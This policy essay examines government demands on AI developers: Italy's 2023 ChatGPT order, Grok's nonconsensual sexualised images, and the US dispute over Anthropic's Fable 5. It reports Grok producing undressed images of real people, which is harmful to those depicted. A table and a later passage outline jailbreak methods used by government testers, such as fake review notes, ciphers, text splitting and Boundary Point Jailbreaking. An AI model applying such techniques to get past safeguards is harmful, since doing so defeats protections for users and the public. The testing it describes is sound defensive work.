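OpenAI's talks with Italy had gone differently three years earlier, when the regulator already had a law to enforce. On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy immediately. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. It also cited a recent leak of users' conversation titles and payment details.

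OpenAI had 20 days to report what it was doing about these problems, and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. It blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day. Like Anthropic in 2026, it had no other practical way to obey, but OpenAI could limit the shutdown to one country.

Altman joined a video meeting with the authority on April 5, along with OpenAI's lawyers and its head of public policy. They said they believed the company was complying with the law, but offered to be more open about its use of data and to strengthen users' rights. On April 11 the authority turned that general offer into a list. To get the order lifted, OpenAI had to do most of the following by April 30:

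- publish a clear notice about how it uses data, and show it to Italians before they sign up
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal ground for training, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead
- let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data
- let people have false information about themselves corrected, or deleted if correction was not technically possible
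- ask users their age as soon as the service returned.

The authority allowed more time for a publicity campaign, due by May 15, and for a proper age verification system, which OpenAI had to plan by May 31 and introduce by the end of September.

ChatGPT came back online in Italy on April 28, after about four weeks. OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a form for opting out of training and a way to request deletion. Italian users had to confirm that they were over 18, or that they were at least 13 and had a parent's consent. None of this required retraining the model, so OpenAI could finish quickly, but the changes were limited. OpenAI said it could not yet correct false statements that ChatGPT made about people, so it offered to delete the information instead, and a child could pass the age check by giving a false answer.

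The authority welcomed the changes but kept investigating. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million after finding, among other things, that the company had no proper legal basis for training and lacked adequate age checks. It also told OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period, and appealed. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

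OpenAI met the regulator's urgent conditions but still received a penalty for its earlier conduct. The annulment came nearly three years after the company had made the changes, too late to affect them. A developer facing an order like this one has to decide within days whether to comply, possibly years before a court rules on whether the regulator was right.

### Grok's sexualised images

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, faced demands from several governments at once in January 2026. Its chatbot Grok operates inside X, the social network that xAI also owned. From late December, users had been replying to photographs of women, and in some cases children, with requests that Grok undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok often did so and posted the result publicly.

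India's technology ministry wrote to X on January 2, demanding a technical review of Grok and a report on its actions within 72 hours. It later extended the deadline to January 7. The ministry warned that X could lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain how it was protecting British users. Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices on January 3 and 8.

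The company at first treated this as a problem with its users. Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and X promised to remove such material and suspend accounts. Malaysia's regulator complained that X's replies relied mainly on users reporting images after Grok had made them and did not address the tool's design. Indian officials also found X's first answer inadequate. They later told reporters that the company had blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts.

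On January 9, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok on the network. This would have reduced the number of images and made abusers easier to identify, but anyone willing to pay could still make them. A spokesperson for the British prime minister called the change "insulting" to victims. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia did so on January 11. Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on January 12 under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue.

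X announced a more substantial change on January 14. It said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers. It said it would also block users from generating such images wherever the images are illegal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation that day. On January 16 he sent xAI a formal demand to stop creating and distributing the illegal images, and gave it five days to show what steps it had taken.

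It is unclear from the dates which government's action led to the change. The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia and Ofcom's investigation all came only days before it, and California's investigation came on the same day. Britain and California probably mattered more commercially, while the two Asian governments had shown that they would act before an investigation was over. Malaysia restored access on January 23 and Indonesia on February 1, after X gave them assurances about new protections.

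Those assurances deserved some caution. After the announcement, nine Reuters reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person had not consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, later in January. X may have stopped Grok from posting such images publicly while leaving much of the ability available in private. A government that checked only the public account could easily have concluded that the problem was over.

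Involving a senior executive did not have the effect here that it seemed to have in Canada. Musk was publicly involved from the beginning, but the company's early offers were weak. He could have ordered an effective restriction on the first day, but seems not to have wanted one until the pressure increased. A chief executive's involvement can speed up an agreement only if they are willing to make the change.

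The Garante came closest to checking the change it had asked for, because it had written down its conditions and could see on OpenAI's website whether most of them were met. Canada's ministers asked about decisions that OpenAI's staff make in private, so they depend on the company or the Safety Institute to tell them whether anything has changed. The Grok restrictions fall between these two cases, since anyone with an account can test them, but only by trying many different requests.

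| | OpenAI and Canada, 2026 | OpenAI and Italy, 2023 | xAI and several governments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | One day to attend a meeting, with no formal deadline for changes | Immediate halt, 20 days to report, then until April 30 for most conditions | 72 hours in India, later extended; four days in Britain; five days in California |
| Who answered | Safety staff, then O'Leary, then Altman | Altman, with lawyers and the head of public policy | Musk and X's safety account in public, with written replies from X to regulators |
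| First offer | Some changes to the model | More openness about data and stronger rights for users | Removing illegal images and suspending users |
| Final change | Looser referral criteria, with promises of a police contact, a review of old cases and a report | Privacy notice, opt-out and deletion forms, and an age question | A block on editing real people into revealing clothing on X, with wider limits where such images are illegal |
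| Who checked it | The Canadian AI Safety Institute, with no published findings | The Garante, which kept investigating and later issued a fine | Ofcom and other regulators, and Reuters reporters, who found that Grok still made such images |

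## How far do developers and governments trust each other?

Canada's ministers had to take OpenAI's word for most of what it promised them after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In the strict sense, one side trusts the other when it relies on the other's word without verifying it. People often use "trust" more loosely for the general mood between two sides, which is hard to check. An official might rely on a developer's word about a fact (a jailbreak is narrow), its competence (its engineers can fix the flaw) or its future conduct (it will ask the official before giving anyone else access). A developer might rely on an official's promise that its model can return to service once a repair passes a test.

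By this definition, a government that tests a model's safeguards is not trusting the developer about them, because it is checking for itself. Testing does not necessarily mean it suspects the developer of lying, since AISI routinely tests leading models. It is more useful to look at cases where one side could not check, or chose not to, and later learned whether the other had been reliable.

### The Mythos access list

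Officials had one such experience with Anthropic shortly before Fable 5 came out. In April the company gave Mythos to 12 American technology and finance companies, then to about 40 more American software companies after consulting security agencies. Foreign governments and businesses also wanted access. According to Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations it planned to admit, many of them abroad, and officials approved it. The company later told officials it had added about 50 more.

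The Washington Post reported the dispute on June 15, citing two unnamed White House officials (서, 2026, *앤트로픽 AI 수출통제에 韓 통신사 의혹*). According to the Post, Anthropic did not name the extra organisations for several days, and officials began to consider export controls (Kim, 2026, *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*). They eventually found that Anthropic had given access to a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. The discovery damaged their confidence that Anthropic could protect sensitive technology and helps explain why the National Security Agency wanted emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out.

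Anthropic's side has confirmed only that the company cut off a telecommunications firm's access when the government asked. *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* identifies the firm as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, which invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023. Samsung Electronics and a Korean government security agency were also in the programme, which makes SK Telecom's access look less like a favour to a shareholder. SK Telecom said there was "no basis" for linking it with China. South Korea's other two carriers, KT and LG U+, told 서 that they had noticed nothing unusual.

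Officials have published nothing to support their suspicion of SK Telecom, but they have a better complaint about the list. They had relied on Anthropic's word about who would get a model that the company called dangerous, and Anthropic then gave it to other organisations. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* quotes the Post as saying that the extra organisations "had already received access" when Anthropic disclosed them. If so, officials could object only after the fact, and it would matter little that nearly all of the 50 were probably harmless.

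Anthropic publicly disclosed the approximate size of the expansion on June 2, when it announced about 150 new organisations. That is much closer to the roughly 161 on the longer list than to the 111 that officials had approved. It also said the expansion followed "several weeks of close collaboration" with outside experts and the government, but by the officials' account, that was true only of the 111.

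The two sides may have misunderstood each other about the list's purpose. No law required Anthropic to get approval, so the company may have seen the list as a courtesy, while officials treated it as a limit. Anthropic has not publicly explained why it took days to name the additions. It may have owed some customers confidentiality, though officials could reasonably have expected it to resolve that issue before giving those customers access.

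The Post's report also calls for some caution, because Jeff Bezos, who owns the Post, is Amazon's executive chairman, and Amazon had warned about Fable 5 just before the export order. Gizmodo pointed this out, although the Post had itself disclosed the ownership. Semafor had reported a suspected Chinese connection two days before the Post did, and Anthropic's side confirmed the request to cut off a telecommunications company. But the numbers 111 and 50, and the delay in providing names, come only from the officials.

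The dispute probably made it harder for Amodei on June 12 to get officials to accept Anthropic's judgement that the jailbreak was narrow. Anthropic had already assured them that Fable 5 was safe, according to Cai and Haslett. A senior official later told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the flaw had damaged the government's trust.

### The August risk report

In August Anthropic published a 186-page report on the dangers of its models. One section covered how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which matters because AI that helps build its successors could make progress too fast for anyone to control. According to the public version, AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

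Anthropic gave a fuller private version to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that, on one of the company's main measures, research was moving 1.97 times as fast as before. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

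The public sentence was barely true of that measure. At 1.97 times its old pace, a company makes about 23.6 months of progress in a year, compared with 24 months at twice the pace, a gap of about eleven days' work. A reader of the public version would not have guessed that the gap was so small, or that Anthropic was unsure whether its pace had doubled. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's later estimate for October was also about two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. With uncertainty that wide, "not yet" was too confident.

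In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But it disagreed with the company about its early-warning threshold, which METR thought those models might already have crossed. This is awkward for officials, because a threshold is useful to them only if the developer tells them promptly when its models may have crossed it.

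Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is reasonable to protect, especially for a company that worries about a race. But the public still has to take METR's word about the redacted evidence, which METR relied on Anthropic to supply.

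Some of the best evidence in Anthropic's favour comes from the same episode. The company gave a critic, METR, the private report and let METR publish its criticism. METR could also disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic had much stronger rights over an earlier review of the report's section on misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and they kept all their conclusions.

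Anthropic's August report also disclosed a mistake of its own, a gap in a classifier that the company had not noticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document. Anthropic revised its earlier assessment of the danger from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. The disclosure would give an official more reason to believe what Anthropic says about its safeguards, but less reason to assume that they are working.

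### Sixteen companies and their promises

Officials have also had to judge whether developers keep longer-term promises. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included attacking their own models to find weaknesses, sharing information about risks with governments and each other, and protecting model weights from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

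Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested how far all 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

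The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on sharing information with government, because both had signed agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, test their models directly. On protecting model weights the average was about 17%, and eleven companies scored nothing. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores.)

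A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company could have kept its promise and still scored zero. This seems most likely for security, since describing how a company guards its model weights may help a thief. The companies had also mostly not promised to publish proof. A high score can also mean little. Most companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they made no images or audio to mark. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot verify the commitments than that companies broke them.

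A smaller study, *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting*, came closer to checking companies' behaviour. In February 2024 it examined their procedures for reporting flaws and submitted test reports to see whether the procedures worked. The table compares six companies that appear in both studies.

| Company | Indicators met by the end of 2024 | Reporting test, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
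| Anthropic | 80% | 13 out of 20 |
| Google | 77% | 20 out of 20 |
| Amazon | 67% | 6 out of 20 |
| IBM | 53% | 5 out of 20 |
| Cohere | 43% | 12 out of 20 |
| Adobe | 37% | 6 out of 20 |

Cohere, a Canadian developer, published much less than Amazon about its practices but did twice as well when someone sent a report. An official who judged Amazon by its documents would have expected a better result from it. However, six companies are too few to establish a pattern, and the second study covers only one kind of promise. Both studies are also old for this industry, and the companies may have improved since.

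### Why developers doubt officials

Developers' main difficulty has been predicting what the US government will do next. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) described a month of reversals. Trump first delayed an executive order that would have created a voluntary reporting system, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. A few weeks later he signed a slimmer order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. Ten days after that, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence.

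Officials then reassured other AI companies that the White House had no plan to extend the export controls to them, according to a report from The Information that Digital Today summarised on June 13. Within two weeks, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The assurance was accurate, since Commerce never sent OpenAI an export order, but it did not mean that a developer's next launch was safe from other government requests.

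The government says it was responding to Anthropic's actions. An official told The Information that the controls followed the company's refusal to fix its models' flaws, and Kessler later testified that they rested on an evaluation of the risk. This explanation has some merit, because models' abilities were changing quickly and an administration that learns of a new danger should be able to change its mind. But Kessler gave Congress few details that would let another developer work out what would lead to similar controls. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about the report that Jassy had raised concerns before the order, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it, according to S&P Global.

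Anthropic also had reason to suspect that officials were punishing it for its politics. Sacks had called the company "woke", and in October 2025 he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was exaggerating dangers to get rules that suited it. In the Pentagon dispute that followed, one federal court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, while another found that the government had responded legitimately to the company's refusal of a contract term.

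In June, however, Sacks wrote that the administration "values Anthropic's technical capabilities" and that the two sides should easily resolve the issue. The request to OpenAI, which has much better political connections, also suggests that officials were worried about the models and not just about Anthropic. But no other developer got an export order, even though Anthropic says its rivals' models could reproduce Amazon's results. A mixture of motives seems most likely. Even that is a problem for a developer deciding whether to rely on an official's promise, because the company cannot fix a political grievance by improving a classifier.

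Developers have to take even more on trust under the testing framework. The director of the National Security Agency sets the classified standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake. The agency probably knows more than any developer about what foreign attackers can do, but a company that thinks the agency has misjudged its model has no published test it can use to show the error.

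### Who the government's testers answer to

Developers have had more chance to observe the technical judgement of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, than that of any other part of the government. Its position became less secure during 2026. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has run it since. The centre stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

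In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

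ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, described a looser arrangement. Two former government officials told the AP that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This account and the previous one probably concern the same change, but an informal request is harder for Congress or a court to examine than a formal transfer.

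A White House official told The Information that the move was a response to coordination problems with Commerce, and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people who make decisions about AI. That is plausible, because in June Lutnick, Bessent, Cairncross and the National Security Agency all had a say over one model. Some people outside government also told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI.

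Critics worry that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. A developer out of favour might have the opposite worry, that testers could be pressed to find a problem that justifies a demand already made. The testers report to Cairncross's and Kratsios's offices, the two that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Nobody has produced evidence of either kind of interference, but now that the centre has stopped publishing, a developer's competitors, foreign governments and the public would have trouble noticing it.

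OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company does not usually lobby to expand an inspector it considers incompetent or hostile. OpenAI may also have been thinking of the alternatives, since a well-staffed technical office is easier to deal with than a cabinet secretary who has little time for the issue.

### What joint testing found

Testers and developers had been working together for well over a year before the Fable 5 dispute. Anthropic published the most detailed account of this work in September 2025. CAISI and AISI had tried to break several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, before and after the company deployed them on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. During critical phases, the company and the testers were in touch every day.

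| What the government testers did | How Anthropic responded |
|---|---|
| Added notes falsely claiming that a person had reviewed the material, which got it past the classifier | Patched the weakness |
| Encoded harmful exchanges so that the usual detection methods missed them, creating a universal jailbreak | Restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack |
| Disguised requests with ciphers and substituted characters | Improved its detection of disguised content |
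| Split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces within a longer passage | Improved its filters |
| Built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak into a universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards |

These are serious findings. Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of treating the universal jailbreak as a single bug, which suggests that it took the testers' judgement seriously. But Anthropic wrote the account itself, does not separate CAISI's discoveries from AISI's, and gives no figures for how well the repairs worked.

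OpenAI's public record is similar. It signed an agreement with CAISI's predecessor on access to its models, and in 2026 it worked with AISI on GPT-5.6. Despite this cooperation, AISI warned that more jailbreaks were likely.

In this kind of testing, the developer takes the risk of trusting the other side. Anthropic gave the testers unprotected models, design documents and lists of known weaknesses, and a leak would have shown attackers how to break Claude. Anthropic continued and widened the arrangement, which is much stronger evidence of trust than a friendly statement would be.

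Officials, in turn, have to trust that the model they test is the one the public will get, and that the developer has told them about the flaws it already knows of. A developer could break this trust without anyone noticing for months.

### Testing during a political fight

The working relationship between Anthropic and the government survived the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, but before Fable 5 launched in June, government testers attacked its safeguards with the company's help. The relationship also survived the export order, at least to the extent that Anthropic's engineers and the government's specialists kept working together while the models were offline.

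But on June 12, the testers' superiors gave more weight to Amazon's report than to the testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak. CAISI's staff may have agreed with the decision, since Kessler described such risk assessments as their job. If they disagreed, nobody has reported that they were able to delay it.

Political decisions also cut off people who were using the models. The export order ended access for AISI, which had helped to test Fable 5. On June 23, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the National Security Agency had lost Mythos 5 as well. At the time, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, was warning that frontier AI could soon speed up both attacks and defence. Some of the agency's staff evidently wanted a model that other parts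 of the government were trying to keep out.

Washington's request in September to keep new models from AISI came without any public complaint about the British testers' competence or discretion. Anthropic apparently complied, although it had given AISI early access to its models for at least a year and had praised the results. Technical staff therefore seem to have kept their confidence in one another, but they could act on it only when their governments and executives allowed them to.

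### What each side said and did

Public expressions of trust in 2026 were a poor guide to behaviour. In September, Lutnick said he trusted Anthropic because it had done what the government asked. But officials can observe that kind of obedience without having to trust the company. That same month, Cairncross's office was asking for the first look at every new frontier model.

Anthropic's friendlier tone is equally hard to interpret. When Fable 5 returned, the company promised to "scale up our government collaboration". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce and pointed to Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. Investors would not like the risk that officials could switch off its main products again, so Anthropic would say much the same whether or not it trusted the government.

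A developer gives up more by granting officials earlier access, so doing so is stronger evidence of trust, but it can also be a response to pressure. OpenAI began showing officials GPT-5.6 before the export order against Anthropic, which looks like a voluntary decision to rely on the government's discretion. The customer-by-customer approval that followed does not look voluntary, because OpenAI objected to making it permanent and had just seen the order against Anthropic.

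By the strict definition, the US government trusted developers most in September, when Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. In early November his administration had still not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News. It may have held back more because it disliked regulation than because it had confidence in the companies. On December 3 the White House announced that six of them had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Officials will then no longer depend only on what the developers tell them, though the developers will have hired the auditors.

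## What would make the next urgent demand easier to handle?

On June 12, 2026, officials had Amazon's report, an afternoon to act on it, and no agreed way to judge how dangerous the jailbreak was. Think tanks, legislators and developers have since proposed many ways to handle the next such report. Most would have given both sides better information that Friday, but few would have settled the dispute over whether Fable 5 should stay online while people investigated.

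### A standing process for jailbreak reports

Amazon's finding reached the government during a phone call about something else. Under the plan CNAS published two weeks later, the finding would have gone to a permanent process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency. Their staff would reproduce the attack, try variations and test it on other developers' models. They would then rate its severity and inform the rest of the government.

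Comparing the model with others is the most useful step. Anthropic said on June 12 that other public models could do the same, but officials had only the company's claim to go on. CAISI could probably have run Amazon's requests on a few rival models within a day. Lutnick would have had much less reason for an emergency order if the weaker models had matched Fable 5, while Amodei would have struggled to justify keeping Fable 5 online if it had done far better on harder software.

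CNAS wants testers to rate a jailbreak on four points, which overlap with the severity scale that Anthropic later proposed:

- Universality is whether it works for one request, for many in one field such as hacking, or across several fields.
- Depth is whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out by itself.
- Unlocks are the dangerous things an attacker gets from it, judged against what is already available elsewhere.
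- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce it.

The jailbreak's severity rating would determine the developer's response. For a mild jailbreak, the developer might only patch the gap. For a worse one, it might repair its safeguards more broadly or limit access to users whose identity it has verified. The most severe option is withdrawing the model from the public, which by all accounts is what officials asked for first.

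CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders are ahead, because the balance can change quickly. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its defences had withstood more than 1,700 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. In February AISI developed a stronger attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which needs only a model's replies. The attacker starts with harmful requests that the model always refuses and adds random distortions to the text until some of the requests get through. The share that gets through shows which changes to the attack are helping, long before the attack works on an undistorted request. The attacker then gradually removes the distortion while keeping that share high.

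Officials who had followed this work would have expected someone to jailbreak Fable 5. According to CNAS, Anthropic disclosed in the model's safety documentation that AISI had found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. CNAS does not call this jailbreak universal. Officials apparently raised no objection to the launch. It is hard to see why Amazon's technique was an emergency three days later, unless it got much more out of the model than AISI's did.

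However, the CNAS plan does not specify how long the testers should take or what happens to the model in the meantime. Amodei and the officials would probably still have argued about those points on June 12, but the dispute would have been over a day or two of testing instead of an indefinite withdrawal.

### Independent evidence and public criteria

The Federation of American Scientists focuses more on testing before release. It wants the Pentagon to bring in assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, so that someone outside the National Security Agency can catch the agency's mistakes. These centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money and have no stake in the result. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

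If one of these centres had already tested Fable 5, it could have given Lutnick a second opinion on Amazon's report. The centre would have been independent of Anthropic but not of the Pentagon, which was fighting the company in court at the time. Officials would therefore have found it hard to dismiss a result in Anthropic's favour, but the company might well have distrusted an unfavourable one.

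The federation concedes that an extra assessor takes time and money. It replies that the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. That is a good answer on setup costs, but it does not help much when officials want to resolve an emergency by evening.

Its other proposal is that NIST, the federal standards institute, publish criteria for who counts as a "trusted partner" with early access to a model. This might have prevented the earlier dispute over who could use Mythos, though it would not have affected the argument about the jailbreak. Anthropic could have checked its roughly 50 extra organisations against a public standard, and officials who objected to SK Telecom would have had to name the criterion it failed.

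### Orders that expire

Two weeks after the export order, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model as capable as Mythos cleared for broad release. Officials have since completed their testing framework but have not published it, so most of the public still cannot tell what clearance requires.

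The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. Officials would have to disclose its use, developers could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. These protections would apply whichever legal authority the president relied on, so they would cover an export letter like Lutnick's. The think tank describes two bills before Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at some of this.

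A time limit would probably have changed June 12 more than any other proposal. Suppose the law had let Lutnick suspend Fable 5 for five days, after which he had to publish his reasons and persuade a judge to extend the order. Amodei's case against a recall would have been much weaker against a five-day pause. Officials would have needed technical evidence by the following Wednesday. They might still have won an extension, since Anthropic took more than two weeks to build a repair they would accept, but they would have had to explain what was still wrong.

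A temporary power to act first and justify the decision afterwards answers the main objection to fixed rules, which is that they slow the response to a real emergency. An official who learns on a Friday that criminals are using a model to break into banks could act without waiting for a hearing. In June, without fixed rules, the government had the models offline within a day but was slow to lift the restrictions, which took another 18 days. A more serious worry is that officials would keep renewing temporary orders and that judges would let them, because courts often defer to the government on national security.

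Deadlines for testers are useful only if it is clear what they should test for. OpenAI published a proposed federal framework in June, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that it explained how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it described the measurement methods, the danger thresholds or the institutions that would assess the models. Without those, a government tester who had to report within five days could meet the deadline and still have nothing useful to report.

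### What a developer can prepare

Officials complained that Amodei was hard to reach. An executive on call at all hours would have made the company easier to reach but, according to the account from Anthropic's side, would have saved little more than an hour. An on-call executive would help much more if the company had decided beforehand what that person could agree to. For example, the company might promise to take a model down for 48 hours whenever a particular office asked and supplied its evidence. Anthropic's June 30 commitments include no such promise.

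Round-the-clock monitoring might have sped up Anthropic's assessment of Amazon's finding enough for Anthropic to call officials on Thursday with its own test results. It would not have brought the finding to Anthropic much sooner, because Amazon reported it promptly. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly of "significant" jailbreaks, but it considered this one minor, so it might not have called even under that promise.

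If Amodei had been able to restrict only part of Fable 5, he could have offered a compromise between keeping it running and switching it off. He could have proposed sending every request to find or repair flaws in code to the weaker Opus 4.8 until the testers had finished. This would have annoyed many programmers but left Fable 5 available for everything else. Some officials might have accepted, but those who wanted anything as capable as Mythos locked down would have refused.

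Once the order arrived, a partial restriction would have required nationality checks. Business customers could perhaps have vouched for their own employees, but checking everyone else would have meant collecting identity documents from a very large number of people, which would have created a privacy problem and a valuable target for thieves. Even if the checks had worked, Lutnick might have issued a broader order, since he reportedly wanted the models offline.

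Several developers have taken steps of this kind, though few of them were designed for a sudden demand.

| Preparation | What developers have announced or done |
|---|---|
| A contact with authority at all hours | Anthropic created the post of chief global affairs officer, but did not promise US officials a contact at all hours in its June commitments. OpenAI promised Canadian police a direct contact |
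| Round-the-clock monitoring | Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports |
| Partial restriction | OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to approved customers, and Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations. Both were new models, which are easier to restrict than one the public already uses |
| Safety staff ready to brief officials | Anthropic promised technical staff to work beside government evaluators during testing before release. OpenAI kept experts in Washington while officials tested GPT-5.6 |

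Anthropic's specialists reached Washington two days after the order. If senior officials had already known them, someone might have called them on Thursday, before positions hardened. But regular contact makes political pressure easier too. An official who knows the safety team could ask it to change a model's political answers, the kind of demand that the Center for American Progress fears. Developers can reduce this risk by recording every request and sending any that aren't technical to their lawyers. Avoiding contact would give them little protection, since Hegseth had no trouble summoning Amodei and giving him a deadline.

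### Amodei's proposed law

Two days before the export order, Amodei had asked for stronger regulation than Trump's. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing for risks including cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas the June 2 executive order had asked developers to volunteer. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposed that developers publish regular risk reports and hire at least one independent evaluator. The plan would let the government block risky models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

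After the summer's disputes, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would go further. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. A developer would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

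Embedded evaluators would have made the most difference on June 12. An outside evaluator who already knew Fable 5's safeguards and could see Anthropic's test results might have told officials that afternoon whether the jailbreak really was narrow. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. The waiting period would have changed nothing, because the dispute was not about building the next model.

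Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases and training that pose an unacceptable risk, through a "well-defined administrative process" that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of assessing risk is immature. The June dispute supports this doubt, since Anthropic and the government interpreted the same finding in opposite ways. Even so, a formal process would at least have made officials put their interpretation in writing.

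David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of an Axios report. He had made much the same charge against Anthropic in 2025. Testing requirements, for instance, might benefit developers that can afford them by shutting out start-ups that cannot. Sacks had argued in September that developers should be responsible for their technology's safety, and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

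Some evidence supports the charge. Leaders of several of Anthropic's largest rivals called for limits at the same time, as one would expect if the rules suited established companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. When an Anthropic draft bill leaked in October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

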